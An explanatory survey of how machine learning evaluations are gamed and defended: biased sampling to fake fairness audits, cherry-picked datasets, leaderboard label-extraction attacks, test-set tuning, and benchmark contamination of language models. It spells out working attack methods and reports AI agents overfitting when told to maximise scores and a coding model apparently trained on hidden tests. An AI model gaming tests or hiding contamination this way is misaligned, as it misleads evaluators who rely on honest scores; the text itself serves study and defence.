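A company can also publish real decisions, selected so that they look fair. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) gives the example of a lender that approves anyone with an income above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, but secretly adds 0.2 to the incomes of one group. If incomes are spread evenly, it approves 70% of the favoured group and 50% of the other. The difference between these rates, here 20 percentage points, is a common measure of unfairness.

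The lender has records of 1,000 decisions and publishes 200 as evidence. To hide the difference between the two groups' approval rates, it takes 60 approvals and 40 refusals from each group, so both appear to have an approval rate of 60%. The simplest method is to choose the cases at random within these quotas. But the favoured group's sample then contains too many refusals, and therefore too many people on low incomes, which an auditor who knows the group's usual incomes might notice.

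Fukuchi and colleagues fill the same quotas, but their program chooses people who keep the sample as close as possible to the full records. It measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement of data points needed to turn one dataset into the other. A standard algorithm for routing goods through a network finds the best selection within seconds for a few thousand records.

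The auditor had the incomes and groups of 200 other applicants, but not the decisions on them. She compared the incomes with those in the published sample, using a statistical test that wrongly flags an honest sample 5% of the time. Over 100 repetitions, the test also flagged the carefully chosen samples about 5% of the time. It flagged the random quotas more often when she looked at each group separately.

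Even a carefully selected sample contains too many people with low incomes. However the lender chooses, 40% of the favoured group's sample must be people it refused, all of whom have incomes below 0.3, but only 30% of the whole group earn that little. With about 100 people from the group on each side of the comparison, the test detects only differences of about 19 percentage points or more. Detecting this ten-point difference would take about 370 people on each side.

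The method also worked on real records. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, tended to give black defendants higher scores. Fukuchi and colleagues selected 2,000 of 4,000 records from a Florida county so that the scores looked much more even across races. Their selection matched the 1,278 records held back for the auditor as closely as a random sample did. However, they used fairly simple checks of the match, because the more general tests they tried were too weak to detect much.

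*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) recommends that auditors not let a company choose the sample, and that they ask for the full records or more data. It also reports that larger samples do most to limit this kind of manipulation. Even an auditor who picks the sample herself can check only the model she is shown. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a company that passes an audit and then deploys a different model. Larger audits and stricter limits reduce how unfair the new model can be, but they don't rule out the manipulation.

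### Fixed suites, registered plans and full reports

Requiring everyone to test on the same datasets is an obvious but incomplete remedy for cherry-picking. From about 2006 to 2011, the UCR archive gave access only to people who informally promised to test on all its datasets. Some still tested on only a few, and Dau and colleagues suspect that some of those left the archive out of their references to avoid attention. A fixed suite also reflects the choices of the people who assemble it. Dau and colleagues admit that theirs reflects its maintainers' interests, which include insects, arrowheads and stars, and data that were easy to collect. When everybody uses the same suite for years, developers can fit their methods to it, or its questions can end up in training data.

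Full reporting is easy, since one chart can summarise any number of datasets and the details can go online. But running every test can take a lot of computing time. Dau and colleagues approve of one paper that used only 17 of their datasets and explained that its method was too slow for the larger ones.

Researchers who can't run the whole suite can use a fixed rule to choose part of it. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) tested rules that select datasets by properties such as size, without using any model's scores. One rule starts with the most unusual dataset and keeps adding whichever is least like those already chosen. The best rule picked five of 112 time series datasets, and the ranking of models on those five had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking on the full set. On 30 datasets for recommender systems, which suggest films or products, the rules did little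 better than a random choice. Researchers could also try several rules and keep the one that favours their model, so to prevent this they would have to commit to a rule in advance.

Rules that do use scores to choose benchmarks can select one with inflated scores. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) describes a simulation in which 30% of the models had inflated scores on one benchmark. One rule never put that benchmark among its first five choices. Another included it in its first five in 90% of trials on a collection of language tasks. This second rule selects benchmarks whose results are hard to predict from the others, and the inflation had made that benchmark's scores harder to predict.

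Registering a plan means declaring the datasets, competing methods, seeds and measures before the experiment. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) recommends declaring seeds in advance or using a fixed procedure that averages over several. Sharma and colleagues think a registered plan could prevent X-hacking if it is detailed enough to cover every model and setting in the search. An auditor can repeat the declared runs but can't prove that there were no others. A machine learning researcher can run the whole experiment privately in an afternoon and register the plan the next day, which would be harder to do with a medical trial because it takes years and involves patients who know about it.

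Komiyama and Maehara considered correcting the p-value by assuming that the reported datasets are the best of all those available. This correction requires an estimate of how many datasets the researcher tried, and it would reject many real but modest improvements. They prefer an inspector who tests the method on other datasets after publication and checks whether its advantage is much smaller there. In the logistic regression example, an inspector who drew five of the 66 datasets at random detected the cherry-picking in 959 of 1,000 trials. The inspector needs the researcher's code and a fair way to draw datasets, but he doesn't have to trust her account of what she tried. He also needs a reason to do the work, and Komiyama and Maehara note that researchers get less credit for checking a result than for announcing a new one.

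## Fitting the test set through leaderboard scores

A competition removes most of the choices that make cherry-picking possible. The organiser picks the dataset and the measure, publishes the test items without their labels, and scores every entry the same way. An entry is usually a list of predicted labels. Kaggle, a company that hosts such contests, typically scores entries on part of the test set and shows the results on a public leaderboard. When the contest closes, it ranks the teams on a private leaderboard by their scores on the rest of the test set.

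Entrants can still learn about the hidden labels from their scores. Suppose a contestant submits guesses of "spam" or "legitimate" for 4,000 emails, then changes one guess and resubmits the list. The number of correct answers goes up by one if the new guess is right and down by one if it is wrong, which reveals the label. Learning every label this way would take about 4,000 submissions, or more than two years at five a day. Faster methods get a little information about all the labels from each score.

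Adaptive overfitting is the inflation of a model's test score caused by choosing the model in response to earlier scores on the same test set. It can be deliberate or accidental.

### Random guesses and a majority vote

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a boosting attack that needs no model and ignores the test items. The attacker submits lists of random labels, keeps those that score 50% or better, and takes their majority vote on each item. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) describes a version that also uses the lists that score below 50%. If there are only two classes, flipping every label turns a list that scores 49% into one that scores 51%.

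With n hidden labels, the accuracy of a random list has a mean of ½ and a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). After flipping, every list scores at least ½. Its average lead over ½ is the average size of a normal deviation, which is √(2/π) standard deviations:

δ = √(2/π) × 1/(2√n) = 1/√(2πn)

For 4,000 labels, δ is 0.0063, so the average list is right 50.63% of the time. On any one item, k such lists are like k voters who are each right with probability ½ + δ. The number of correct votes averages k/2 + kδ, with a standard deviation of about √k/2. The majority is wrong only if the count falls below k/2, which is 2δ√k standard deviations under the average. Therefore:

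public accuracy ≈ Φ(2δ√k) = Φ(√(2k/(πn)))

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a normal variable lies less than a given number of standard deviations above its mean. For 4,000 labels, the formula gives:

| Random submissions | Accuracy on the public leaderboard | Accuracy on unseen labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 50% |
| 400 | 60% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 69% | 50% |
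| 4,000 | 79% | 50% |

The last column never changes because the scores contain no information about labels that weren't used to calculate them. Zheng tried the attack with 1,000 labels and 1,000 submissions and reached about 80%, close to the 79% the formula predicts. Without flipping, half the lists go unused, and 400 submissions give about 57% instead of 60%.

The attacker doesn't have to know which items count towards the public score. An accuracy of 60% would rarely win a contest, but a contestant with a good model could randomise only its low-confidence predictions. If 400 of those counted towards the public score, the contestant would get about 79% of them right after 400 submissions.

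### Reading labels from the log loss

Many contests ask for probabilities instead of labels and score them by log loss:

log loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the contestant gave to the true class of item i. Lower scores are better, and a confident mistake raises the score sharply. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) showed that this score can reveal several labels at once, because an attacker can choose probabilities that make every combination of those labels produce a different loss.

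His example has two items and three classes, here called A, B and C. For the first item, the attacker submits probabilities of e⁻² for A, e⁻¹ for B and the remainder for C, or about 13.5%, 36.8% and 49.7%. For the second, he submits e⁻⁸, e⁻⁴ and the remainder, or about 0.03%, 1.8% and 98.1%. If the first item is really A, it costs 2, and if the second is really B, it costs 4, so the average loss is 3. The nine possible losses are:

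| | Second item is A | Second item is B | Second item is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item is A | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| First item is B | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| First item is C | 4.35 | 2.35 | 0.36 |

A reported loss of 3 therefore reveals both labels. In a larger test set, the attacker probes a few items at a time and gives the three classes equal probabilities on the items he hasn't reached. Each of those items adds ln 3 to the total whatever its label is, so he can subtract their contribution. The number of items he can probe at once depends on how precisely the contest reports its scores. Six items have 3⁶ = 729 possible combinations of labels, and Whitehill found probabilities that kept all 729 losses far enough apart to distinguish, but he couldn't do this for seven items.

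He tried the attack in a 2017 Kaggle contest on cervical cancer screening, whose first stage reported the loss on all 512 test images. After 98 submissions, he had every label and a perfect loss of 0.00000. This ranked him fourth of 848 contestants, tied with several others, without training a classifier. For the second stage, the organisers added more images but kept scoring the public leaderboard on the same 512, so he stayed near the top for about two weeks. The final ranking used the whole set, and he fell to 225th because he had submitted equal probabilities for the new images, which made up 75% of it.

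The contest therefore protected its $100,000 prize money. But even 225th place was ahead of most contestants, partly because the final score still included the 512 images whose labels Whitehill knew. He recommends ranking contestants only on items that never contributed to a reported score.

### Extra accounts and stolen answers

Contests limit how often each team can submit, but a team can get around the limit by opening more accounts. In June 2015, the organisers of the ImageNet challenge, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, announced that a group at the Chinese technology company Baidu had done this to exceed the limit of two submissions a week. The organisers said the group had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months, and asked it not to submit again for a year. The announcement did not establish how much accuracy the group gained by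 breaking the rules.

A private leaderboard can't protect a contest if the answers are available somewhere else. In 2019, the Malaysian pet adoption site PetFinder.my ran a Kaggle contest to predict how quickly animals would find homes. In January 2020, Kaggle disqualified the winning team, disclosing that the team had obtained answers to the private test and hidden them in its entry. The team didn't need to infer the answers from scores, so this was not adaptive overfitting.

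### Publishing fewer scores

Blum and Hardt proposed a defence called the Ladder, which publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by some margin η, and rounds the published score to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Someone running the boosting attack then learns almost nothing from most random lists, because each new best score makes the next one less likely.

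The Ladder also comes with a guarantee. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so a contestant can set a new record only about 1/η times. All he learns is when the records came and what they were, which allows very roughly (k/η)^(1/η) different histories for k submissions. Given a history, his next submission no longer depends on the hidden labels in any other way, so ordinary statistics apply. The chance that the score of a fixed classifier is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). Multiplied by the number of histories, this remains small if ε²n is larger than about (1/η) × ln(k/η). Setting ε equal to η gives an error that grows no faster than:

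(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

On an ordinary leaderboard, the boosting attack causes an error that grows like √(k/n). Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies this error by ten but raises the Ladder's error bound by less than 30%. No method can get the error below about √(log k/n), even if the contestant fixes all the classifiers in advance.

The guarantee requires a lot of data. Zheng estimates that a precision of ten percentage points takes about 1,000 labels, and a precision of one point takes about a million. The top teams in a contest are often less than one point apart. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest through a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, and only a few places in the top ten changed. The contest had shown little overfitting, so this test mainly confirms that the Ladder does little harm to an honest ranking.

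Zheng found a way around the version that sets its own margin. That version estimates the margin from how much the new guesses differ from the previous best, so a contestant who changes only a few guesses faces a small margin. Correcting one label raises the accuracy by 1/n, which equals the margin and so isn't enough. Correcting two raises it by 2/n, while the margin rises only to about 1.4/n. So an attacker can swap one 0 and one 1 at a time and keep the swaps that produce a new score.

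A contestant with several accounts is a problem for any version of the Ladder, because each account has its own record to beat. With M accounts, Zheng's error bound becomes (M log k/n)^(1/3). If the contestant opens a new account for every submission, the Ladder publishes every score, as an ordinary leaderboard does. Showing only exact ranks instead of scores doesn't help either. An attacker with two accounts can recover every label by changing one predicted label at a time and checking which account ranks higher.

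*Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) shows that an attacker with a single account can beat the Ladder by choosing features one at a time. The attacker submits a separate model for each available feature. The last model to set a new record uses a feature that happens to fit the leaderboard data, so the attacker keeps that feature, tries adding each of the others, and repeats the process. On simulated data with 120 cases and 1,000 features unrelated to the outcome, ten rounds cut the mean squared error on the leaderboard to about 0.4. The expected error on new data was still about 1, no better than always predicting the average.

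This attack takes almost 10,000 submissions and works on small datasets. To counter it, Chaibub Neto and colleagues publish the average score over several random resamples of the leaderboard data, which obscures the small differences the attacker relies on. Medical contests need this protection more than most because a clinical trial may supply only a few hundred cases, and more are hard to collect.

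### New test sets for old benchmarks

Adaptive overfitting seems to be much rarer in ordinary use than in these deliberate attacks. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues followed the original procedures to collect new test images for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Researchers had been testing on the old images for years. Accuracy on the new images was 11–14% lower for ImageNet and 3–15% lower for CIFAR-10, according to the summary in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026).

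This drop is more likely to have come from slight differences between the old and new images, despite the effort to match them, than from overfitting. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and most of the improvement carried over to the new images. If researchers had improved their scores by fitting the old images, the newer models should have lost much of their lead on the new ones.

Roelofs and colleagues then looked for the same problem in over a hundred Kaggle contests (*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, 2019). They compared public scores, which teams could see during the contest, with scores on the private data, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Kaggle was a harder test in one respect, because contestants compete for money and can submit many times. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls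 public scores a remarkably good guide to the private ranking, even in contests with thousands of teams.

### Why honest reuse does less harm

Mania and colleagues proposed in 2019 that choosing models by their test scores causes less overfitting than it otherwise would, partly because models trained for the same benchmark tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two equally good models are tested on 4,000 items. If each is right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they disagree about 380 items, and chance typically separates their scores by about 0.5 percentage points. If they disagree about only 80 items, chance separates their scores by about 0.2 points, so choosing the higher score exploits chance less.

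The number of classes also matters. With two classes, a wrong guess reveals the right answer, which is why flipping works in the boosting attack, but with ImageNet's 1,000 classes it leaves 999 possibilities. Blum and Hardt suggest another reason, which is that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect using the Ladder on themselves.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested the idea that successful methods are simple to describe. A short description has little room for information about particular test items. In their experiments, an AI agent based on Claude developed models for eight tasks, from image recognition to language modelling. It could query a held-out set repeatedly but saw only its score. On all eight tasks, its scores on fresh examples closely followed its scores on the held-out set.

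Another agent then had to rebuild the models from the training data and a summary of at most 32 tokens. In 38 of 41 cases, its score was within 5% of the original or better. The first agent also did just as well when told only whether each attempt beat its previous best, rather than given the actual score, so it evidently made little use of the small score differences that an attacker would exploit.

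The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the held-out examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score on the held-out examples was more than 10% better than on fresh ones. Rebuilding the models from a 128-token summary identified all 38 and wrongly flagged six of the other 64. However, these agents could train directly on the held-out examples, which makes overfitting much easier than seeing only a score.

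### Tuning on the test set

Many researchers tune models on the test set, although textbooks forbid it. Fregonara and colleagues list well-known image and language models whose developers chose settings using the same examples that produced the published scores, often because the official test labels were secret. To measure the effect, they trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as how fast the model learns, then compared the combination that did best on a validation set with the one that did best on the test set.

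| Benchmark | Average gain from tuning on the test set, in percentage points | Runs in which both methods chose equally good settings |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08–0.18 | 48% |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 0.72–1.56 | 41% |
| MRPC (recognising paraphrases) | 0.99–1.58 | 13% |

The ranges cover eight models on each benchmark. In most cases, the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The gain was similar for all the models, so the rankings stayed the same, except that one pair of neighbouring models swapped places on each of two benchmarks.

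Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set if they disclose it. But the rankings in their experiment held because every model got the same treatment. On MRPC, the best model scored 86.23% and the second-best 85.96% when neither was tuned on the test set. If only the second-best had been tuned on it, that model would have scored 87.13% and taken first place. The experiment also covers a single random search with 30 tries, so it provides little evidence about a search that learns from each score, or about hundreds of groups using the same test set for a decade.

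### Automated research and leaderboards with many scores

An AI system that keeps modifying itself can query a test set far more often than a person would. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, had a language model propose up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds. A program tested them all on the same 2,000 examples and accepted the best one if it raised the score. Over 30 runs, the program accepted about 390 changes, 75 of which did not improve performance on 50,000 fresh examples.

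These mistakes had little effect on the final result. The classifiers improved by 7.04 percentage points on average, and the reused examples overstated this by only 0.43 points. The reused set measured total progress fairly well but was poor at identifying which changes had helped. This weakness would matter if each change also made the system slower or less safe.

Sun and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that reveals to the language model only which change, if any, was accepted, and requires more evidence as the search goes on. It accepted about three changes per run instead of 13, and none of them were false. The final improvement was almost the same, at 7.02 points. They tested the rule on one dataset with a fairly small language model, so larger systems may behave differently.

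Modern language model leaderboards may be easier to overfit than older contests, because they publish a score for each of several tasks. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, point out that the Ladder works by making new records rare. If users can weight the tasks freely, a model can set a record under one weighting without being the best overall. Allouah and Duchi prove that, with such weighting, the number of test examples needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of tasks, until it reaches about the square root of the number of submissions.

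They demonstrated the problem with a variant of the boosting attack on stored results from four language model benchmarks. Each submission randomly assigned every question to one of two existing models, and the final submission followed a majority vote of those that had scored well. When the leaderboard published only new records in the overall score, the attack produced an entry that ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials. When the leaderboard also published the task scores of any submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task, the figure rose to 95.2%. On one of the benchmarks, HELM Lite, it rose from 0.8% to 99.2%.

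The attack used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than a leaderboard would normally accept from one team. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development. Finding out would require tracing which published scores influenced later models and testing those models on new questions, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet.

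## Test questions in the training data

A model that has trained on the test questions and their answers can score well with a single submission, whereas inferring hidden labels from leaderboard scores takes hundreds or thousands. In ordinary research, such leakage mostly happens by accident, when somebody splits or prepares the data carelessly. Language models are also subject to contamination, in which the training text contains the test questions or close paraphrases of them. Developers train on much of the public web, where many well-known benchmarks are available with their answers.

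### Leaks in ordinary research

The simplest leak is a duplicate. Suppose a hospital has two X-rays of every patient, and a developer randomly assigns 80% of the images to the training set and 20% to the test set. About 80% of the test images will then show a patient who also appears in the training set. A classifier that recognises the patient, perhaps by an old rib fracture, can repeat the diagnosis it learned without using any information from the lungs. The developer can prevent this by assigning both of a patient's X-rays to the same set.

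Preparing the data before splitting them into training and test sets can also leak the answers. Suppose a researcher has 100 patients, half of them ill, and 10,000 measurements that are random coin flips. A typical measurement will match the diagnosis for about 50 patients, but the best of the 10,000 will match it for about 69. If she picks that measurement using all the patients and then splits off a test set, it will be right for about 69% of the test patients but only half of new patients. Other preparation steps, such as subtracting the average of all 100 patients from each measurement, do much less harm, because the average reveals almost nothing about any one patient.

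A feature can also reveal the answer, as chest drains do in X-rays of collapsed lungs. In hospital records, a prescription for antibiotics can reveal a diagnosis of pneumonia. No method of splitting the data exposes this problem, because the prescriptions are in both the training set and the test set. Somebody who knows how the hospital keeps its records has to check whether each feature would exist when the model makes its prediction.

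### Copies, paraphrases and practice questions

Contamination is exact if the training text contains a test question word for word, with or without its answer, and paraphrased if it contains a reworded or translated version. Developers often check for contamination by searching their training text for strings of words from the test, which finds exact copies but misses paraphrases.

A developer can also generate thousands of questions that resemble the test's in topic and format, and train a model on them. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, call this "benchmaxxing" and reserve "benchleaking" for training on the test's own questions. Benchmaxxing is harder to condemn, because a model trained on many school maths problems has probably become better at school maths. But its score is still a poor guide to how it will do on problems it wasn't prepared for.

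### How many copies it takes

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of exact contamination on small language models with 34 to 344 million parameters. They pretrained the models on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems. Each copy included the worked solutions. Models trained with up to 10 copies did about as badly as those trained with none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum.

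The models had memorized the solutions. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell to roughly zero, as low as those of uncontaminated models. The 100 copies were also a very large share of the training text. One copy of the test set is about 1.4 million tokens, and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion, so the copies made up about 2% of the total. However, larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so a model with hundreds of billions of parameters may need far fewer for the same gain.

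Contamination affected the loss, which measures how well a model predicts the text of the solutions, long before it affected the score. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the loss on the test set with a standard formula:

loss = E + C₀ × C^(−α)

C is the amount of computing used in training, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. E, the loss that would remain with unlimited computing, was 3.594 without contamination. Adding a single copy of the test set to the training data brought almost every model's loss below that figure, which is lower than the formula predicts for any amount of computing without contamination. This comparison assumes that the formula holds for computing budgets far beyond those in the experiment.

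Randomness in a model's output also easily disrupted memorised solutions. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick an unlikely one. A model with a 99% chance of getting each token right completes a memorised solution of 100 tokens 37% of the time, and one of 400 tokens 2% of the time. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, so it avoids these errors. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly contaminated ones.

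Further training on fresh web text weakened the effect, because the copies made up a smaller share of the training data. Fine-tuning on MATH's training set lowered the test loss of models trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set, but raised it for models trained on more, apparently because they lost some of the solutions they had memorised. A developer might therefore suspect a leak if fine-tuning on a benchmark's training set makes test results worse.

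### When the gain survives rewording

Looking for a collapse on reworded problems is an easy check for contamination, but it doesn't always work. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 small programming tasks, each with a unique key and four possible answers. Nothing in a task revealed which answer went with its key, so a model that had not seen the answer could only guess. He fine-tuned two copies of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, so that for every task one copy had seen the answer and the other had not.

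Training on the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. When Singh reworded the tasks, the gain was almost the same, at 3.2 to 10.3 points. After he restructured the tasks more deeply, it was still 2.8 to 5.6 points.

Singh's models only had to memorize a link between a key and an answer, and rewording a task didn't change that link. Schaeffer and colleagues' models had to reproduce whole solutions, and they were too small to solve the reworded problems. Multiple-choice questions about facts are probably closer to Singh's case. If a model has learned from a leaked question that a certain enzyme breaks down a certain sugar, it can use that fact however the question is worded. The model has learned something true, but its score still overstates how many such facts it can recall.

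Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested the effect of leaking benchmark questions into a model's fine-tuning data. They leaked half the questions from each of six mathematics and science benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to a model with 7 billion parameters, along with worked answers from a stronger model. Before fine-tuning, the model averaged 27.2% on the six benchmarks. Fine-tuning on clean data raised this by 11.2 points to 38.4%, and adding the leaked questions raised it by another 8.8 points to 47.2%.

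### Looking for traces

Anyone with access to a model's token probabilities can look for signs of memorisation. A simple detector calculates the loss on each question or answer and treats an unusually low loss as evidence that the text was in the training data. Researchers measure such detectors by AUC, which here is the chance that the detector rates a random leaked question as more suspicious than a random unleaked one, so guessing scores 0.5.

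In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on a model with 8 billion parameters whose developers had planted test questions in the training data a known number of times. On three benchmarks, a detector based on the model's loss had an AUC of 0.53 to 0.55 for questions planted once, 0.69 to 0.72 for those planted 16 times, and at least 0.995 for those planted 64 or 256 times. In a model like this, the detector can therefore easily find heavy contamination, but it does little better than chance on questions planted once.

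Another popular test gives a model the first part of a question and checks whether it can complete the rest. In an earlier study, Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the first 60% of the words of each problem in MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. The model completed 54.6% of the problems exactly.

Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, examined how often the completion test gives false alarms. He tried it on seven open models with 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics contest. The models could not have seen most of these problems. They still completed 8.6% of them exactly when shown 80% of the text, because many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n". They completed none exactly when shown 60% or less. Wu and colleagues' result therefore holds, but a measure that accepts near matches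 gave false alarms even at 60%.

Anand also compared different models' completions of the same question. If models from several companies all complete it, the ending is probably predictable. This comparison removed most of the suspicious cases for models outside the Qwen2.5 family, but a Qwen2.5 model still stood out on 11.4% of MATH-500 questions.

A model can pass the completion test and still have benefited from a leak. DeepSeek made some of its small reasoning models by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math models on the output of a larger reasoning model. These fine-tuned models hardly ever completed a MATH-500 problem that models from other families couldn't. They may have kept the skill that Qwen2.5-Math gained from the leaked problems but lost the exact wording, though Anand says his results don't prove this.

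### How later training hides a leak

Developers can remove the traces of a leak, even unintentionally, and still keep most of the benefit. Reasoning models usually go through reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. In GRPO, the method Wang and colleagues used, the model answers each question several times, and training makes the better answers more likely.

The researchers trained their contaminated model with GRPO, using only clean questions. The AUC of the loss detector fell from 0.75 to 0.61. With more training, several detectors did little better than guessing. The model still averaged 45.6% on the six benchmarks. A model given the same kinds of training without any leaked questions averaged 40.5%, so about 5 points of the original 8.8-point advantage remained.

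To explain this, Wang and colleagues looked at the gap that such detectors rely on:

G = average loss on correct answers to unleaked questions − average loss on correct answers to leaked questions

The larger G is, the easier it is to tell the two groups apart. GRPO includes a safety measure called clipping, which compares a token's new probability with its old one. If the ratio has passed a set limit, GRPO leaves that token out of further updates. Wang and colleagues argue that clipping mostly affects unusual correct answers, which are more common for unleaked questions. Training then concentrates on the typical correct answers. For unleaked questions, these can still become more probable, so their loss falls faster and G shrinks.

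The proof makes simplifying assumptions, but an experiment supports it. With clipping switched off, the detector's AUC stayed at 0.73. Ordinary fine-tuning on additional clean data didn't hide the leak either, so the model was not simply forgetting the questions.

The detectors did even worse when models were trained on the leaked questions last. Wang and colleagues took four finished reasoning models and fine-tuned them only on leaked questions with worked answers. One model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, and the others' rose by 3 to 9 points. The best detector had an average AUC of only 0.52 to 0.66, depending on the model. The models also became more confident on the half of the questions they had not seen. Some of the improvement may therefore have been ordinary learning from good examples, which a detector of memorised questions can't be expected to find.

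### A model that recites the test

Qin and colleagues used a stricter test, which gives a model no part of the question it might have memorised. They tested base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to hold a conversation. Evaluators normally show a base model a few solved examples followed by a new question, and stop it once it has answered. Qin and colleagues let it keep writing. A base model tends to continue in the same format, so it writes another question and answers it. If that question is in the benchmark, with the same options and the same answer, it was almost certainly in the model's training data.

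They tried this with 20 benchmarks on four open base models from Chinese companies. They counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer, but they ignored differences in spacing and capital letters. The table shows five of the benchmarks.

| Share of test questions reproduced | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) |
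|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After answering one HumanEval problem, Baidu's model wrote out the next four in their original order, each with its reference program. It also reproduced a misspelling of "example" in one of them. Long runs of questions in the right order suggest that the training text included a copy of the dataset. This doesn't show that anyone at Baidu cheated, since HumanEval has been public since 2021 and many copies are online. The other three models reproduced nothing from OpenBookQA, so developers can evidently avoid such a leak.

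The test can produce both false positives and false negatives. WinoGrande, a benchmark of ambiguous sentences, consists of pairs that differ by one word, so a model given one sentence can often guess the other. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of it, and Qin and colleagues don't count this as evidence of a leak. A model may also not reproduce a question it was trained on, so a result of 0% doesn't prove that the training data were clean. The strict matching rule can also miss leaks. HumanEval+ adds more tests to the HumanEval problems, but Baidu's model reproduced only 6.1% of it, probably because the reference programs are different.

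### From first to last

Qin and colleagues then calculated an "Anti-Hack" score, which counts every leaked question as wrong. Baidu's model had the highest average of the four models on the 20 benchmarks, but the lowest after this adjustment.

| | Original average | Anti-Hack average |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

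The Anti-Hack score is a lower limit, because a model could have answered some of the leaked questions anyway. On HumanEval, the adjustment cut the score of Baidu's model from 100% to 3.7%, although the model could surely have solved more than 3.7% of these short problems without having seen them. Its real average and rank lie somewhere between the original and adjusted figures.

Suppose each model could have honestly answered a share s of the leaked questions that it got right. Its fair average is then:

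fair average = Anti-Hack average + s × (original average − Anti-Hack average)

For Baidu's model, this is 68.6 + 16.6s, and for Tencent's it is 78.6 + 1.3s. Baidu's model comes last if s is below about 0.52 and first if s is above about 0.65. The other models scored around 80% on the benchmarks as a whole, so it is quite possible that s is above 0.65. The experiment therefore shows that the lead of Baidu's model can't be trusted, but not that the model is the worst of the four.

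### Coding agents that know the hidden tests

Qin and colleagues also repeated two recent studies of coding agents. These agents can sometimes look up answers during a test, but the studies were about what the models had learned beforehand.

For MaxxBench, published in October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from an existing benchmark, DeepSWE, and updated the tests to match. When Qin and colleagues repeated the evaluation, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are consistent with developers having trained the models for the original tasks, but the changed tasks may also just be harder. Testing a model known not to have trained on DeepSWE on both sets of tasks would help to settle this.

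The other study, a November 2026 report from R40 Research that has not been peer reviewed, examined Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that evaluators grade with hidden tests. In 23.3% of Kimi K3.1's attempts, its output included a rule that appeared only in the hidden tests, as if the rule were part of its instructions. This never happened with its predecessor, Kimi K3. When the researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, Kimi K3.1 still followed the original rule.

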